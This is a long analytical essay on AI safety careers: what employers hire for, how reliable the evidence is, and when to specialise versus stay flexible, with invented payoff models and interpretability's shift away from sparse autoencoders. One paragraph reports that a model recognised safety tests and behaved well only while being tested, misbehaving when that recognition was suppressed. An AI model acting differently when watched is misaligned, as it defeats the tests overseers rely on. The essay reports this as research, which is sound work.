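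Repeating this for all the skills produces a nested structure, with broad skills such as reading and reasoning at the base and specialised skills that depend on them above. Across 70 million job changes, careers tended to follow this structure from broad skills towards specialised ones. Specialised skills that fitted the structure well brought higher wages and took longer to learn than those that were largely independent of other skills.

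This gives some support to both sides. Aptitude-first planners are right that broad skills are useful in many places, but people who had added specific skills to them, as path-first planners recommend, earned more. However, a pattern of job requirements can't establish that people have to learn skills in that order. Occupations that require programming mostly employ graduates, nearly all of whom can reason and write, so the imbalance would appear even if those abilities didn't help them learn to program. Someone deciding what to study first could ask three people who already do the job what they had to relearn because they had skipped something earlier.

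## What AI safety employers hire for

Even if Nadia's work at the logistics firm is much like operations work at an AI safety nonprofit, the nonprofit may not want to hire her. Employers may ask for more than a job requires, or for something that people outside the field can't easily get. Evidence about what employers want comes from job advertisements, surveys, interviews, and people they have turned down.

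### What the advertisements ask for

The largest source of evidence is the study of 3,654 advertisements that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The tags cover only the main skills each job requires. The table shows how often the most common tags appeared, except for management at AI companies, for which the study gives no figure.

| Skill tag | All 3,654 advertisements | 645 at AI companies | 349 leadership roles |
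|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Research | 43.0% | 37.1% | 8.6% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 14.0% | 33.8% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Operations | 19.2% | 6.5% | 35.5% |
| Information security | 18.7% | 48.7% | 6.0% |
| Management | 14.0% | – | 52.4% |

The first column adds up to more than 100% because many advertisements have two or three tags. Nearly half of the advertisements for software engineers also have a research tag, as do nearly half of those for policy staff.

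Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek placed nearly half of the information security advertisements on the board (314 of 683). If all six stopped hiring, a security engineer would have far fewer AI safety jobs to apply for, but could still work outside the field, for example at a bank.

The leadership roles are those with words such as "Chief", "Head" or "Director" in the title. Only 30 of the 349 have a research tag, and the study's author concluded that turning researchers into leaders is probably the wrong way to fill these jobs. That doesn't follow, because the tags describe the job and not the background of the person hired. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, by the same author, guesses that a significant share of the people who lead AI safety nonprofits are or used to be researchers. If so, organisations often appoint current or former researchers to jobs they advertise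 as management.

The study has other limits. The board lists only jobs that 80,000 Hours considers high-impact, and it probably misses senior posts most often, because organisations fill many of those without advertising. An organisation may also advertise one job twice, or use one advertisement to hire several people. The operations figure is too high, because until mid-2024 the operations tag also covered strategy. A rough correction lowers it to about 15%.

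To measure a shortage, we would need to know how many suitable people there are as well as how many jobs, so even a perfect count of advertisements would measure only demand. In *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, Topaz, agucova and Bates expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and programmes for everyone else to train about 300. The job board carried roughly 520 research advertisements a year, which would be one for every four or five new research fellows. It carried about 350 a year for operations or management, which would be slightly more than one for each of the other fellows.

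This comparison is crude because some people complete several fellowships and an experienced manager may not need one. Still, it suggests that a beginner who chooses research because 43% of advertisements mention it has overlooked how many other people are competing for those jobs.

### Too few people to supervise

MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025 to find out how to prepare people for jobs. The main constraint on technical organisations was a lack of senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher with eight hours a week for supervision can supervise two beginners who need four hours each, or eight people who need one hour each. An organisation short of supervisors may therefore reject a very promising beginner whom it could easily afford to pay.

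Employers therefore preferred people who could set their own direction and contribute straight away. That is sensible for each organisation, but beginners learn to work independently partly by being supervised. If every organisation waits for another to do the training, the field will still be short of supervisors in five years. A few larger organisations had room for more staff, but internal headcount rules kept them from hiring.

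Employers most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a respected colleague who had worked with her. They learned more from this than from credentials, interviews or even publications. They put little weight on ordinary academic references, because professors call all their students brilliant.

Karnofsky advises people to look for colleagues who would give them a glowing reference, but such a reference is less useful to an AI safety organisation that doesn't know the colleague. A sales director may write that an applicant is the best manager he has had in ten years, and he may be right, but the organisation doesn't know him or how good the other managers were. It would learn more from a lukewarm sentence by a research lead whose standards it knows. People who aim at a specific AI safety path have an advantage because they start working with such people sooner.

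The work needn't last long. Employers value fellowships partly because they give someone three months to watch a candidate. Some interviewees thought this too short to tell researchers who can work alone from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many people. Both could be right, because an employer can learn fairly quickly that someone can't do the work but needs longer to learn whether they can do it alone.

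Employers also wanted two kinds of experience that are hard to get inside the field. One is production engineering, which means building and changing the systems that customers use. At the leading AI companies, engineers who put safety measures into products have to make a model refuse dangerous requests more often without making it worse at coding or following ordinary instructions. This work usually requires years of experience as a software engineer in industry. The companies tend to fill these jobs with their own engineers, so a person might get one by first joining the company in another role.

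Employers also hire for experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies existed or how Congress differs from the executive branch. They could learn that from a book, but they would learn when to raise an issue, or how to stay on good terms with an official who opposes them, mainly by working in or close to government.

MATS Research describes these findings as a synthesis of impressions and gives few counts, so readers can't tell whether 4 or 20 of the 23 interviewees held a particular view. It also spoke to fewer people about governance. Its finding that fellowships are crucial to hiring deserves some caution because it runs a fellowship itself.

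### Experience from outside, context from inside

Small organisations seem to want much the same people. BlueDot, a training organisation, spoke to hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. Few applicants have five years' experience in AI safety, so these employers accepted an excellent record on similar projects elsewhere. For example, an engineer might have shipped code at a large technology company, or a policy lead worked directly with government.

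But they also wanted candidates to explain in their own words why the risks from AI matter, and preferably to have made career choices that reflected this. Most of these organisations have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the pay at technology companies, so they look for people who have reasons besides pay to join.

Aptitude-first planning is a good way to build a track record, but a poor way to show commitment to AI safety. An applicant who has spent ten years getting better at operations without ever mentioning AI may look uncommitted to an employer, while one who has spent two years reading, volunteering and going to conferences may look committed but inexperienced. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, organisations hiring senior operations staff want someone both experienced and committed, but mostly have to choose between these two kinds of applicant.

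Building experience first would make sense if field context took much less time to acquire than experience. In the 2025 survey of 38 leaders, 80,000 Hours heard that one to three years of general policy experience is plenty for someone who wants to be useful in AI policy. BlueDot's introductory course takes 30 hours. In a separate 2026 inquiry into generalist hiring, one organisation said it hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who learned enough about the field in weeks and made the organisation much more efficient.

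An organiser from the field who read that inquiry doubted the claim about weeks, at least without much individual mentoring, and worried that people who make such claims have low standards. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives a similar picture of fieldbuilding, where staff have to judge which kinds of people the field will need or which projects donors should support. Its author had already organised an effective altruism community but still relied on six months of full-time training with a mentor.

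The employers in the inquiry disagreed about whether research managers need a background close to research. One thought that even a strong project manager would struggle without one. Another thought she could learn the context in weeks, and that seniority mattered more. Marta could therefore be an excellent candidate at one organisation and fail the first screening at the next, even if the two jobs were the same.

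Employers also disagreed about whether to look first for commitment or competence. Some put commitment first because they thought a new colleague could learn about the field later but would be hard to persuade that its work mattered. Others put competence first because they thought anyone willing to accept the pay and the uncertainty probably cared enough already. Employers can misjudge commitment. For example, a former civil servant who is deeply worried about AI but has never heard the field's usual terms may seem indifferent.

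Employers hiring grantmakers have often chosen commitment over experience. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people make grants for AI safety, and describes many of them as quite junior. A grantmaker who works on AI governance said it was usually better to hire a young person with the right values and initiative, and let them learn, than to hire an experienced outsider. The grantmaker thought that even advocates with years of practice learn little about which of their actions reduced risk, because the results are slow and hard to trace.

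The argument is convenient for the grantmaker, who had also started young. It may still be correct about what advocates learn, and it doesn't really contradict the employers who value government experience. Someone can spend ten years in a ministry and learn how to get a memo to the minister without learning whether the policy in it was any good.

The 38 leaders also said they found it hardest to hire great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Someone aiming at a specific path can't learn Mandarin in three months or choose where they were born. For someone who already has one of these advantages, learning about AI safety is probably the quickest way to become unusually useful.

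### Several reports and a small circle of informants

The reports all describe a shortage of experienced people who need little guidance, and most mention senior operations or management. The reports are not independent of one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

| Evidence | What it rests on | Connections and interests |
|---|---|---|
| Job-board study | 3,654 advertisements | Depends on which jobs 80,000 Hours lists and how it tags them |
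| MATS Research | 23 interviews | Runs a fellowship for researchers |
| 80,000 Hours | Survey of 38 leaders | Runs a job board and an advising service |
| BlueDot | More than ten hiring managers | Runs an introductory course |
| Topaz and colleagues | About 30 conversations with leaders, and experience of hiring | Announced a new programme for generalists in the same post |
| Inquiry into generalist hiring | Seven interviews and a written answer at first, then 25 more interviews | Two people who were trying to move into the field themselves |
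| *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* | Published posts from about three years, five interviews and informal conversations | Same author as the job-board study |

The last of these shouldn't count as further confirmation. Its author says that most of it draws heavily on MATS and Ryan Kidd, and that the part on grantmaking draws heavily on staff at Coefficient Giving. Kidd also gave guidance on the 23 interviews and commented on a draft of the review. Topaz and both people behind the inquiry into generalist hiring commented on the draft too. Their comments probably made the review more accurate, but they also mean that much the same people contributed to several of the reports.

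MATS Research, 80,000 Hours and BlueDot didn't name their respondents, so outsiders can't tell how many people responded to more than one of them. Some overlap is likely, because a field of perhaps 1,100 full-time equivalents can't have very many people who run organisations. If the same chief executive told all three that she couldn't find a chief of staff, one unfilled job would be counted three times.

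The job-board study is the most independent source because it relies on what organisations advertised rather than what they told an interviewer. It supports the claim that organisations want management and operations skills in leadership jobs. It doesn't cover how much field context people need or how hard the jobs are to fill, so the interviews matter most on those points.

### Unfilled jobs and rejected applicants

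Around July 2025, a job seeker described applying for about 25 jobs at effective altruist organisations, each with hundreds of candidates. Siobhan Ball (2025), in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, argued that the supply of willing people far exceeded demand, and that organisations were wasting money on long searches when a decent candidate was already available. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, raised a similar objection in February 2026, asking why organisations don't create more jobs if problems are urgent, strong people are applying and there is money to pay them.

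Both wrote about effective altruist employers in general, but the pattern exists in AI safety too. One organisation in the inquiry into generalist hiring received 670 applications for a single special projects job. One professional interviewed went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, told Nick that applicants with great credentials often lack the context or the particular combination of skills that a job requires. He also said that a field can need more people even when its organisations don't have enough managers to take them on.

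Nick replied that the first answer describes any employer with plenty of applicants. An organisation with 300 good applicants takes whoever will be useful soonest and has no reason to train anyone. He contrasted this with technology companies during the COVID-19 pandemic, which expanded quickly and hired people who weren't yet a perfect fit. On the second answer, he argued that if management is the constraint, funders should pay for managers and training. Another commenter compared the appeals for talent to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city and runs out after 50 customers.

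80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, from 2018, explains that fields lack people with specific skills rather than talented people in general. Specific requirements are harder to meet, so a shortage can be a sign that most people would not get the job. A typical hiring round accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants, so even an organisation that accepted three times the usual share would turn away at least 70%.

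Both sides can be accurately describing the same hiring round. Suppose 600 people apply, of whom 30 could do the job well. A quick first screening lets through 20 of those 30, along with 57 of the other 570. The employer spends weeks assessing these 77 people, about three quarters of whom couldn't do the job well, and concludes that good people are hard to find. It hires one of the 30 capable applicants and rejects the other 29, ten of them at the first screening.

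That example explains the rejections, but not why some jobs stay empty. Topaz and colleagues report that advertisements for non-research jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five meet the core requirements. By contrast, one hiring manager in the generalist inquiry regularly saw at least 20 who looked ready for the next stage. Different definitions of "qualified" may explain part of the gap. Topaz and colleagues' definition includes strong commitment and substantial knowledge of AI safety as well as general competence.

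If only 3 of the 30 able applicants know the field, an employer that insists on this knowledge may well hire nobody. Whether it should insist depends on how long the other 27 would take to learn the field, and people disagree about whether that takes weeks or much longer. Hiring someone who needs two months to learn would be better than leaving the job empty for six, but the vacancy may do less harm than hiring someone who needs two years of help from a senior researcher who has no time.

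A commenter on Nick's post thought employers were wrongly choosing people with a couple of years in effective altruist jobs over outsiders who had held far more responsibility. Another quoted a Google executive who said in 2013 that the company valued ability to learn above expertise when hiring. Someone else pointed out that Google then had nearly 50,000 employees. One bad hire would matter little there, but would make up a fifth of the staff at a five-person nonprofit.

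Organisations gain more from being selective when the gap between the best candidate and the next is larger. A commenter replying to Ball cited a 2024 survey in which leaders in effective altruism estimated the value of that gap.

| Job | Median difference in value between first and second choice | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|
| Junior | $50,000 | $88,737 |
| Senior | $225,000 | $455,278 |

If these figures are right, one more outstanding applicant is worth a lot, even when hundreds have already applied. But Ball noted that only seven people had answered. Another commenter calculated that, taken literally, the answers meant an employer would be about as happy with its first choice working two thirds of the week as with its second choice working full-time, which he found hard to believe. The respondents had seen their first choice at work and could only imagine the second, and they had reason to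 want their long search to have been worthwhile.

He also doubted that employers could reliably identify the best candidate. The SAT, an American university entrance test with many more questions than any work test, can't separate students whose scores are close. If an organisation repeated its hiring round five times with different questions, it might choose three or four different people. In that case, the second or fifth candidate is often as good as the first, and the field is short of jobs and supervisors. Coming second therefore doesn't show that a path-first planner was aiming at the wrong role.

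Ball also heard from someone at an animal advocacy job board, which had published about 3,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024. Employers had to readvertise 18% of the roughly 380 high-impact jobs, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Readvertising is better evidence of a shortage than what employers say, because they had some reason to search again. However, the board counted jobs as high-impact partly because they required scarce skills, so the higher rate is unsurprising. Nobody seems to have published equivalent figures for AI safety.

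In most labour markets, an employer who can't fill a job raises the pay. 80,000 Hours explained in 2018 why small organisations hesitate to do this. If a nonprofit pays ten people £60,000 each and has to offer £66,000 to attract an eleventh, fairness may require it to raise everyone's salary to match. The eleventh hire then costs £126,000 a year in salary and raises. That is a good reason to leave some jobs empty, but it also means the organisation prefers a vacancy to paying that much to fill it.

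Employers and applicants make the same complaints outside AI safety. *‘It feels challenging to break through’* (Munis, 2026) cites a LinkedIn survey in which two thirds of recruiters said it had become harder to find qualified people, although applications per job had doubled since spring 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, describes managers who can't find experienced engineers, even though experienced engineers rarely get a reply when they apply. Some of those managers have stopped reading what strangers send them because of impressive applications written with AI. AI safety employers report similar applications, so some of the mismatch probably has little to do with commitment or field context.

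When employers can't trust written applications, they rely more on people they know, which favours applicants who can afford to volunteer, travel and wait. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* raises the possibility that the field is selecting for people who can tolerate long uncertainty rather than those who would contribute most. A 45-year-old operations director with a mortgage may be the kind of person employers say they want in surveys, but she may give up before she meets any of them.

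### Records of who was hired and how they did

All this evidence concerns what employers ask for and whom they choose, so it can't show whether they choose well. The generalist inquiry points out that employers who put commitment first and those who put competence first make different predictions about which new hires will struggle, and that nobody has tested either prediction systematically.

Organisations could test them by recording a few facts about everyone they hire: years of relevant experience outside the field, months spent in or around AI safety, work test score, and whether the employer knew the referee. A year later, a supervisor would rate the person's work on a fixed scale and estimate how many hours of help they had needed. The hours matter because employers say scarce supervision is why they are so selective.

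One organisation couldn't learn much from its own records, because with ten people from outside the field and ten from inside, chance could easily produce a gap of half a standard deviation between the groups' ratings. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance with 100 people in each group, but getting that many would require perhaps 40 organisations to share anonymous records of five people each.

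Organisations that compare only the people they hired could still draw the wrong conclusions. An employer suspicious of outsiders will hire only exceptional ones, so the outsiders in its records would look better than outsiders in general. Organisations could reduce this problem by drawing lots when two finalists seem equally good and one has little context. They could also find out what the rejected finalists were doing two years later.

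If people hired from outside AI safety needed more help for the first three months and then did as well as everyone else, employers would have good reason to hire more of them, and people could safely build experience elsewhere first. If they were still behind after a year, it would be better to start learning about AI safety early. If a recommendation from a known colleague predicted performance no better than a work test, the contacts people make by aiming at a specific path would help them get jobs without making them better at the work.

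## What flexibility is worth when priorities may change

Someone who prepares for exactly what AI safety employers want today may find that they want something else by the time she is ready. Staying flexible would guard against this, but would probably leave her less skilled at whatever turns out to matter. Economists have studied a similar choice for companies that must decide whether to build a factory before they know how much they will sell.

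### The value of deciding later

Suppose a company can build a factory for £100 million. The factory will earn £180 million over its life if demand is strong and £60 million if weak, and the two are equally likely. Its expected earnings are therefore £120 million, so a company that invests whenever expected earnings exceed the cost will build it.

But suppose the company will know in a year how strong demand is. If it waits, it can avoid building when demand is weak. If demand is strong, it will make £70 million, which is £10 million less than if it had started now. Since there is a one-in-two chance of strong demand, waiting is worth £35 million on average, compared with £20 million for building now. The extra £15 million is option value, the value of being able to decide later, when one knows more.

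Dixit and Pindyck set out this approach in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. The term "option" comes from finance, where an option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A company that could build a factory has a similar right, which it gives up when it builds.

Option value requires uncertainty, later information and a cost of reversing the decision. If the company already knew that demand would be strong, it would have no reason to wait. If it would know no more in a year than it does now, waiting would only lose it a year's sales. And if it could sell an unwanted factory for the full £100 million, it could build now and make either £80 million or nothing, an average of £40 million, which is better than waiting.

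While she waits, a person choosing a career can do moderately useful work and build skills that many employers want. But she can't get back years spent on the wrong specialism, and unlike a company, she can't sell the specialism to someone else.

### A specialist and a generalist over ten years

Suppose several interventions might reduce the risk from AI, such as interpretability research, better security or a treaty on computing power, but only one will turn out to matter much. To use invented numbers, a specialist does 10 units of good a year if she chose the right one and 2 if she didn't, while a generalist does 5 a year on any of them. After two years, everyone learns which is right. A generalist can then retrain as a specialist in it in one year, while someone who specialised in a wrong one needs three. Nobody does any good while retraining.

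| | First two years | Retraining | Remaining years | Total over ten years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Specialist, right intervention | 2 × 10 = 20 | None | 8 × 10 = 80 | 100 |
| Specialist, wrong intervention | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 years | 5 × 10 = 50 | 54 |
| Generalist | 2 × 5 = 10 | 1 year | 7 × 10 = 70 | 80 |

If p is the specialist's chance of having chosen correctly, her expected total is 100p + 54(1 − p). This exceeds the generalist's 80 when p is above about 57%. Someone who thinks two interventions are equally likely to be right would therefore do better to stay a generalist for now.

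Over four years, the right specialist does 40 units. The wrong specialist can't finish retraining in time, so she carries on as she is and does 8. The generalist does 20 whether or not she retrains, because a year of no output followed by a year at 10 equals two years at 5. Specialising is now better when 40p + 8(1 − p) exceeds 20, or p is above 37.5%, so the person who was torn between two interventions should pick one.

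In this model, flexibility doesn't keep gaining value as the horizon gets longer. Once everyone has retrained, they all do 10 units a year, so extra years add the same amount to each total. The threshold is 37.5% for four years or fewer, 50% for five, and 57% for six or more. On these numbers, someone who expects at least six useful years therefore doesn't need a precise forecast of how many.

The threshold depends much more on how long it takes to recover from a wrong choice. In the next table, only the recovery time changes, and the horizon stays at ten years.

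| Years the wrong specialist needs to retrain | Her total | Specialising pays if p is above |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 74 | 23% |
| 2 | 64 | 44% |
| 3 | 54 | 57% |
| 5 | 34 | 70% |

If a specialist can retrain as quickly as a generalist, she should specialise even when she thinks her choice is probably wrong. So before deciding to stay flexible, a person should find out how much of the specialism she could use elsewhere, which varies widely between occupations.

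### How priorities changed in interpretability

Wiblin says mechanistic interpretability, the study of AI models' internal workings, has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, so many people have recently had to decide whether to specialise in it.

Many of them worked on sparse autoencoders, small networks that translate a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to an idea people could recognise. In April 2024, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024) listed two main goals for Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which were to build sparse autoencoders for larger models and to understand the method better.

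In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the same team tested whether the method could help detect requests with harmful intent. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, and disguised some of the requests with tricks that had not appeared in the training data. The linear probe was nearly perfect. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't even learn the training examples, and one based on about 20 features learned them but did noticeably worse on the new requests. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

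Other groups had found similar problems when they used autoencoders to change a model's behaviour or remove its knowledge. Smith and colleagues decided to give less priority to basic research on autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They planned instead to study differences between models, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

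The team announced a broader change in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, around the beginning of December 2025. It had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely, and would instead choose problems by how much they mattered for safety and measure progress on tasks with a clear result. Its main reasons were that progress on the ambitious goal had been disappointing and that newer models behaved in ways worth studying directly. Nanda (2025) presented the change at about the same time in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

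The team went from making sparse autoencoders its main goal to a different view of the whole subject in about twenty months. If people who knew the method so well changed their minds that quickly, a student choosing a specialism shouldn't be very confident that she has picked the right one. Her choice therefore involves the uncertainty that option value requires.

Later information did arrive, but it took different tests as well as time. Google DeepMind says that in the first six months after an influential paper on autoencoders, its team learned little about whether they would be useful. The team was measuring how accurately autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity, and nobody knew how accurate they needed to be. It learned far more once it compared them with other methods on practical tasks.

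The information is also less clear than in the invented model, where everyone learns the answer after two years. The team says it can't rule out that the ambitious approach would work with more time. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the new approach, objects to combining interpretability tools with a test of whether some chosen measure improves. Autoencoders didn't disappear either, since Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of them for other researchers to use. A generalist who had waited until the end of 2025 would still have had to decide which experts to believe.

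The researchers themselves seem to have lost fairly little by reversing course. The team says their skills, tools and tastes "transfer well" to other safety problems, and gives an example from Anthropic. In the company's usual safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour fell to zero, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When interpretability researchers found a pattern in its internal activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Years of working with the insides of models had prepared them for this job, even though they didn't understand in any detail how the model worked, and sparse autoencoders did no better than a pattern derived from one pair of contrasting prompts.

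Here a deep skill turned out to be useful for several problems, so the researchers had some flexibility without being generalists. If they can move to a neighbouring problem in a year or less, their situation is closer to the top row of the second table than to the original model, and specialising was a reasonable bet even at fairly poor odds.

This is weaker evidence about beginners. The team's members are describing their own transition, and they already had jobs, colleagues and computing power. A student who spent 2024 improving autoencoders in the hope of being hired had none of these and may have found employers less interested in her work. There seems to be no record of what happened to such people. A move from interpretability to, say, treaty negotiation would also take much longer. Both changes come from one team, so they don't show how often priorities change in security or policy.

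### English and Scottish degrees

People are often uncertain about themselves as well as the world. A graduate may be right that security will matter but find that she dislikes the work. Britain has had something like an experiment on how much it helps to try several subjects before choosing one.

English students apply to study a particular subject before they leave school, and usually study little else at university. Scottish students typically take several subjects for two years and then choose. *Discovering One's Talent* (Malamud, 2009) examined how often each group went into an occupation unrelated to their degree.

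Early specialisation has two opposite effects on how often graduates switch fields. English graduates, who specialise earlier than Scots, know more about their subject, so they lose more by leaving it. But they also chose it with less idea of whether it suited them, so more of them will have chosen badly. The English should therefore switch less often than the Scots if subject knowledge matters most, and more often if a good match matters enough.

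Among people who graduated in 1980, the English switched more than the Scots, by about 6 percentage points in Malamud's preferred estimate. Roughly 42% of the Scots switched. Welsh students, who choose as early as the English, switched about as often. During university, 18% of the Scots changed subject, compared with 7% of the English, so the Scots were not simply less inclined to change their minds. Switching rates did not clearly differ between the English and the Scots in medicine, business or education.

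Norton (2009), in *Should students specialise early or late?*, called the differences fairly modest and pointed out that Scottish degrees are typically a year longer. The extra year matters less than it seems to, since many Scots start university a year earlier and finish with about the same total years of education. But Norton is right that the differences are fairly modest. If 100 students delay their choice by two years, perhaps six of them avoid ending up in unrelated work, while the other 94 give up some depth.

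Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much someone loses by choosing wrong. In *Breadth vs. Depth*, Malamud (2010) found that graduates who switched earned about 7% less than others in their first year, but the gap had closed six years later. If the gap shrank steadily, switchers lost about a fifth of a year's pay in total, much less than the three years of work lost in the invented model. English and Scottish graduates earned about the same on average, both at the start and after six years.

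The Scots seem to have gained about as much pay from choosing better as they lost by specialising later. They may have gained more in other ways, because someone who leaves a subject she dislikes for a job she enjoys is better off even on the same salary. For a person new to AI safety, the results support trying several kinds of work but give no reason to think that spending longer on it is better.

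### What top performers did when they were young

People who argue for trying many things sometimes point to top performers. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets on 34,839 leading scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players. It found that the best adults had usually practised their own discipline less when young than people just below them, practised other disciplines more, and improved more slowly at first. World-class athletes, for example, had on average played two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. German Nobel laureates had studied or worked in more fields than winners of the top national science prize, and took longer to get their first professorship.

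They also found that outstanding young performers and outstanding adults are mostly different people. Among athletes, 82% of those who competed internationally as juniors never did so as seniors, and 72% of senior internationals hadn't done so as juniors. So out of 100 junior internationals, 18 would reach the senior level. Those 18 would be 28% of senior internationals, which implies about 64 seniors. The two groups would include 146 different people, of whom 18, or 12%, were in both.

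Despite this figure, early success in sport predicts later success. In the same review, the odds of reaching senior international level were about 49 times as high for junior internationals as for other athletes. Most senior internationals come from the second group only because it contains more than 99% of athletes. The figure therefore gives a student who is already exceptionally good at interpretability research no reason to slow down.

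A more serious problem with the findings about practice is that they may reflect selection. People who started slowly reach the top only if they have unusual talent, determination or luck, so the slow start can look like the cause of their success. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) compares the findings with the success of short players in American professional basketball. Short men get into the league only if they are exceptionally good in some other way, so their success doesn't show that being short helps. The same kind of selection can make research vision and collaborative skills seem to conflict among the researchers whom employers meet.

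The geneticist Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), made this criticism formally. Early and adult performance can be positively correlated in the whole population yet appear negatively correlated among the elite because of how the elite is selected. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* found the same pattern in simulations and in records of chess players and athletes. The results depended heavily on the sample and on how narrowly the researchers defined the elite.

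Güllich and colleagues argued that neither a narrow range of scores nor the tendency of extreme results to become less extreme could explain why the relationship reverses among the best performers. They did not anticipate the objection that selection can explain it. Some of their samples are also very small, such as the chess comparison between 15 players who reached the world's top three and 9 who ranked fourth to tenth.

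One of the studies in the review is less open to this criticism because it compares different periods in the same careers. It found that scientists, artists and film directors tended to produce clusters of their most influential work after several years in other fields or styles. But everyone in it had a career of at least ten years, so it can't show what happened to people who explored and never established themselves.

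Most of the evidence on early breadth is about children, so even if breadth helps them, it may not help adults. A 12-year-old who plays three sports still has ten years to concentrate on one, while a 28-year-old who divides her week between policy, security and interpretability has less time and may need a job by the spring. To find out whether she should divide her time this way, researchers would have to follow everyone who enters a field with broad or narrow preparation, including those who leave.

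### Options that expire

Like a financial option, the chance to change careers becomes worthless after a certain date. In the invented model, the generalist's ability to retrain is worth 30 units over ten years, on top of the 50 she would do without retraining. Over four years it is worth nothing. Forecasts of when AI will automate research may set the deadline for the field, but a person's own circumstances also limit when she can change careers. She may be able to live on savings for a year at 27 but not at 33, when she has a child and a mortgage.

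Waiting can also become a habit. Dixit and Pindyck write about waiting for information that is "better (but never complete)", and there will always be another result due next year. Someone who means to choose later should decide in advance when to stop waiting and what would change her mind. She might give herself until next September, try two kinds of work, and commit to the one where an experienced person would rather have her help. If she can't name anything she might learn by then that would affect her choice, waiting gives her no option value.

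Some information is available only to people who specialise. Suppose the generalist in the model never learns which intervention is right because she isn't close enough to any of them, while specialists learn it after two years as before. She then does 50 units over ten years. Even a specialist in a wrong intervention does 54, so specialising in almost anything is better than remaining a generalist.

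That is an extreme case, since results often reach outsiders too. Smith and colleagues published theirs, and anyone who could follow the argument could learn in an afternoon what had taken them months. But to find out whether she was good at interpretability research, a reader would have to do some herself, probably for long enough to get past the stage where everyone is bad at it.

*Incentives to Discover Talent*, a theoretical paper, compares a person who keeps testing one talent with a person who tests several. If talents all vary in the same regular way, she does best by trying different ones, even when her first result is good. Specialising is a better way to discover talent if talents don't all vary this way, or if she builds skill as she goes. People probably do build skill as they go in most AI safety work. She could spend a month each on interpretability, policy and security and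 learn which she likes as a beginner, but with practice she might be better at the one she found hardest at first.

The paper also finds that people experiment more when employers compete for them and specialise more when one employer dominates. Some kinds of AI safety work have few employers, which may lead people to specialise earlier than they should.

### Varied specialists and hedged individuals

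What is best for one person may not be best for the field. Suppose ten people face two equally likely interventions for ten years, using the numbers from the original model. If all ten remain generalists, they do 800 units in total. If five specialise in each intervention, the five who chose correctly do 500 and the others do 270, for a total of 770. If all ten specialise in the same one, they do either 1,000 or 540, which is also 770 on average.

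A varied field avoids the worst result, which is valuable if the aim is to prevent a disaster and the last few hundred units matter less than the first. It doesn't necessarily do more good in total than a field of generalists who are hedging, but with only four years it does, producing 240 units compared with 200.

The ten-year comparison leaves out teaching. A generalist can retrain in one year only if someone can teach her. If nobody has worked on the right intervention, she may need two years, and the ten generalists' total falls to 700. In the varied field, five people already know the subject. If they can help the other five retrain in two years instead of three, the total rises to 820. The five specialists in the wrong intervention have also done something useful if the field learned from their failures that it was wrong, as happened to some extent with sparse autoencoders.

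People who read the same advice and compare notes at the same conferences won't automatically choose different specialisms. If ten people all think the first of two interventions has a 60% chance of being right, each has a good reason to specialise in it, and nobody will work on the second. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a related complaint, that a generation of AI safety researchers had acquired a "very marginalist mindset", meaning that they look for the best small addition to what others are already doing. The commenter thought large parts of the field no longer had enough ambition, but said the complaint wasn't mainly about pragmatic interpretability.

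The team's advice to other interpretability researchers is also about the margin. It wants more of them to choose problems with measurable results, and some to keep attempting complete reverse-engineering, which it calls "one bet among several". This is consistent advice for a field with hundreds of interpretability researchers, but it would be poor advice if it led all of them to choose problems with measurable results.

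A person deciding whether to specialise in an intervention should therefore consider how many others are working on it, as well as how likely it is to succeed. She may do more good by joining three people on an intervention with a 30% chance of being right than as the two-hundredth person on one with a 50% chance. But she also takes a risk on everyone else's behalf. In the model, a specialist who turns out to be wrong does 46 units less than one who was right, and in practice she may lose her income as well. Funders who want people to work on neglected interventions could offer to pay for their retraining if the work leads nowhere. In the model, a grant that shortened retraining from three years to two would lower the minimum chance of success at which specialising makes sense from 57% to 44%.

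## How short timelines and automation change the choice

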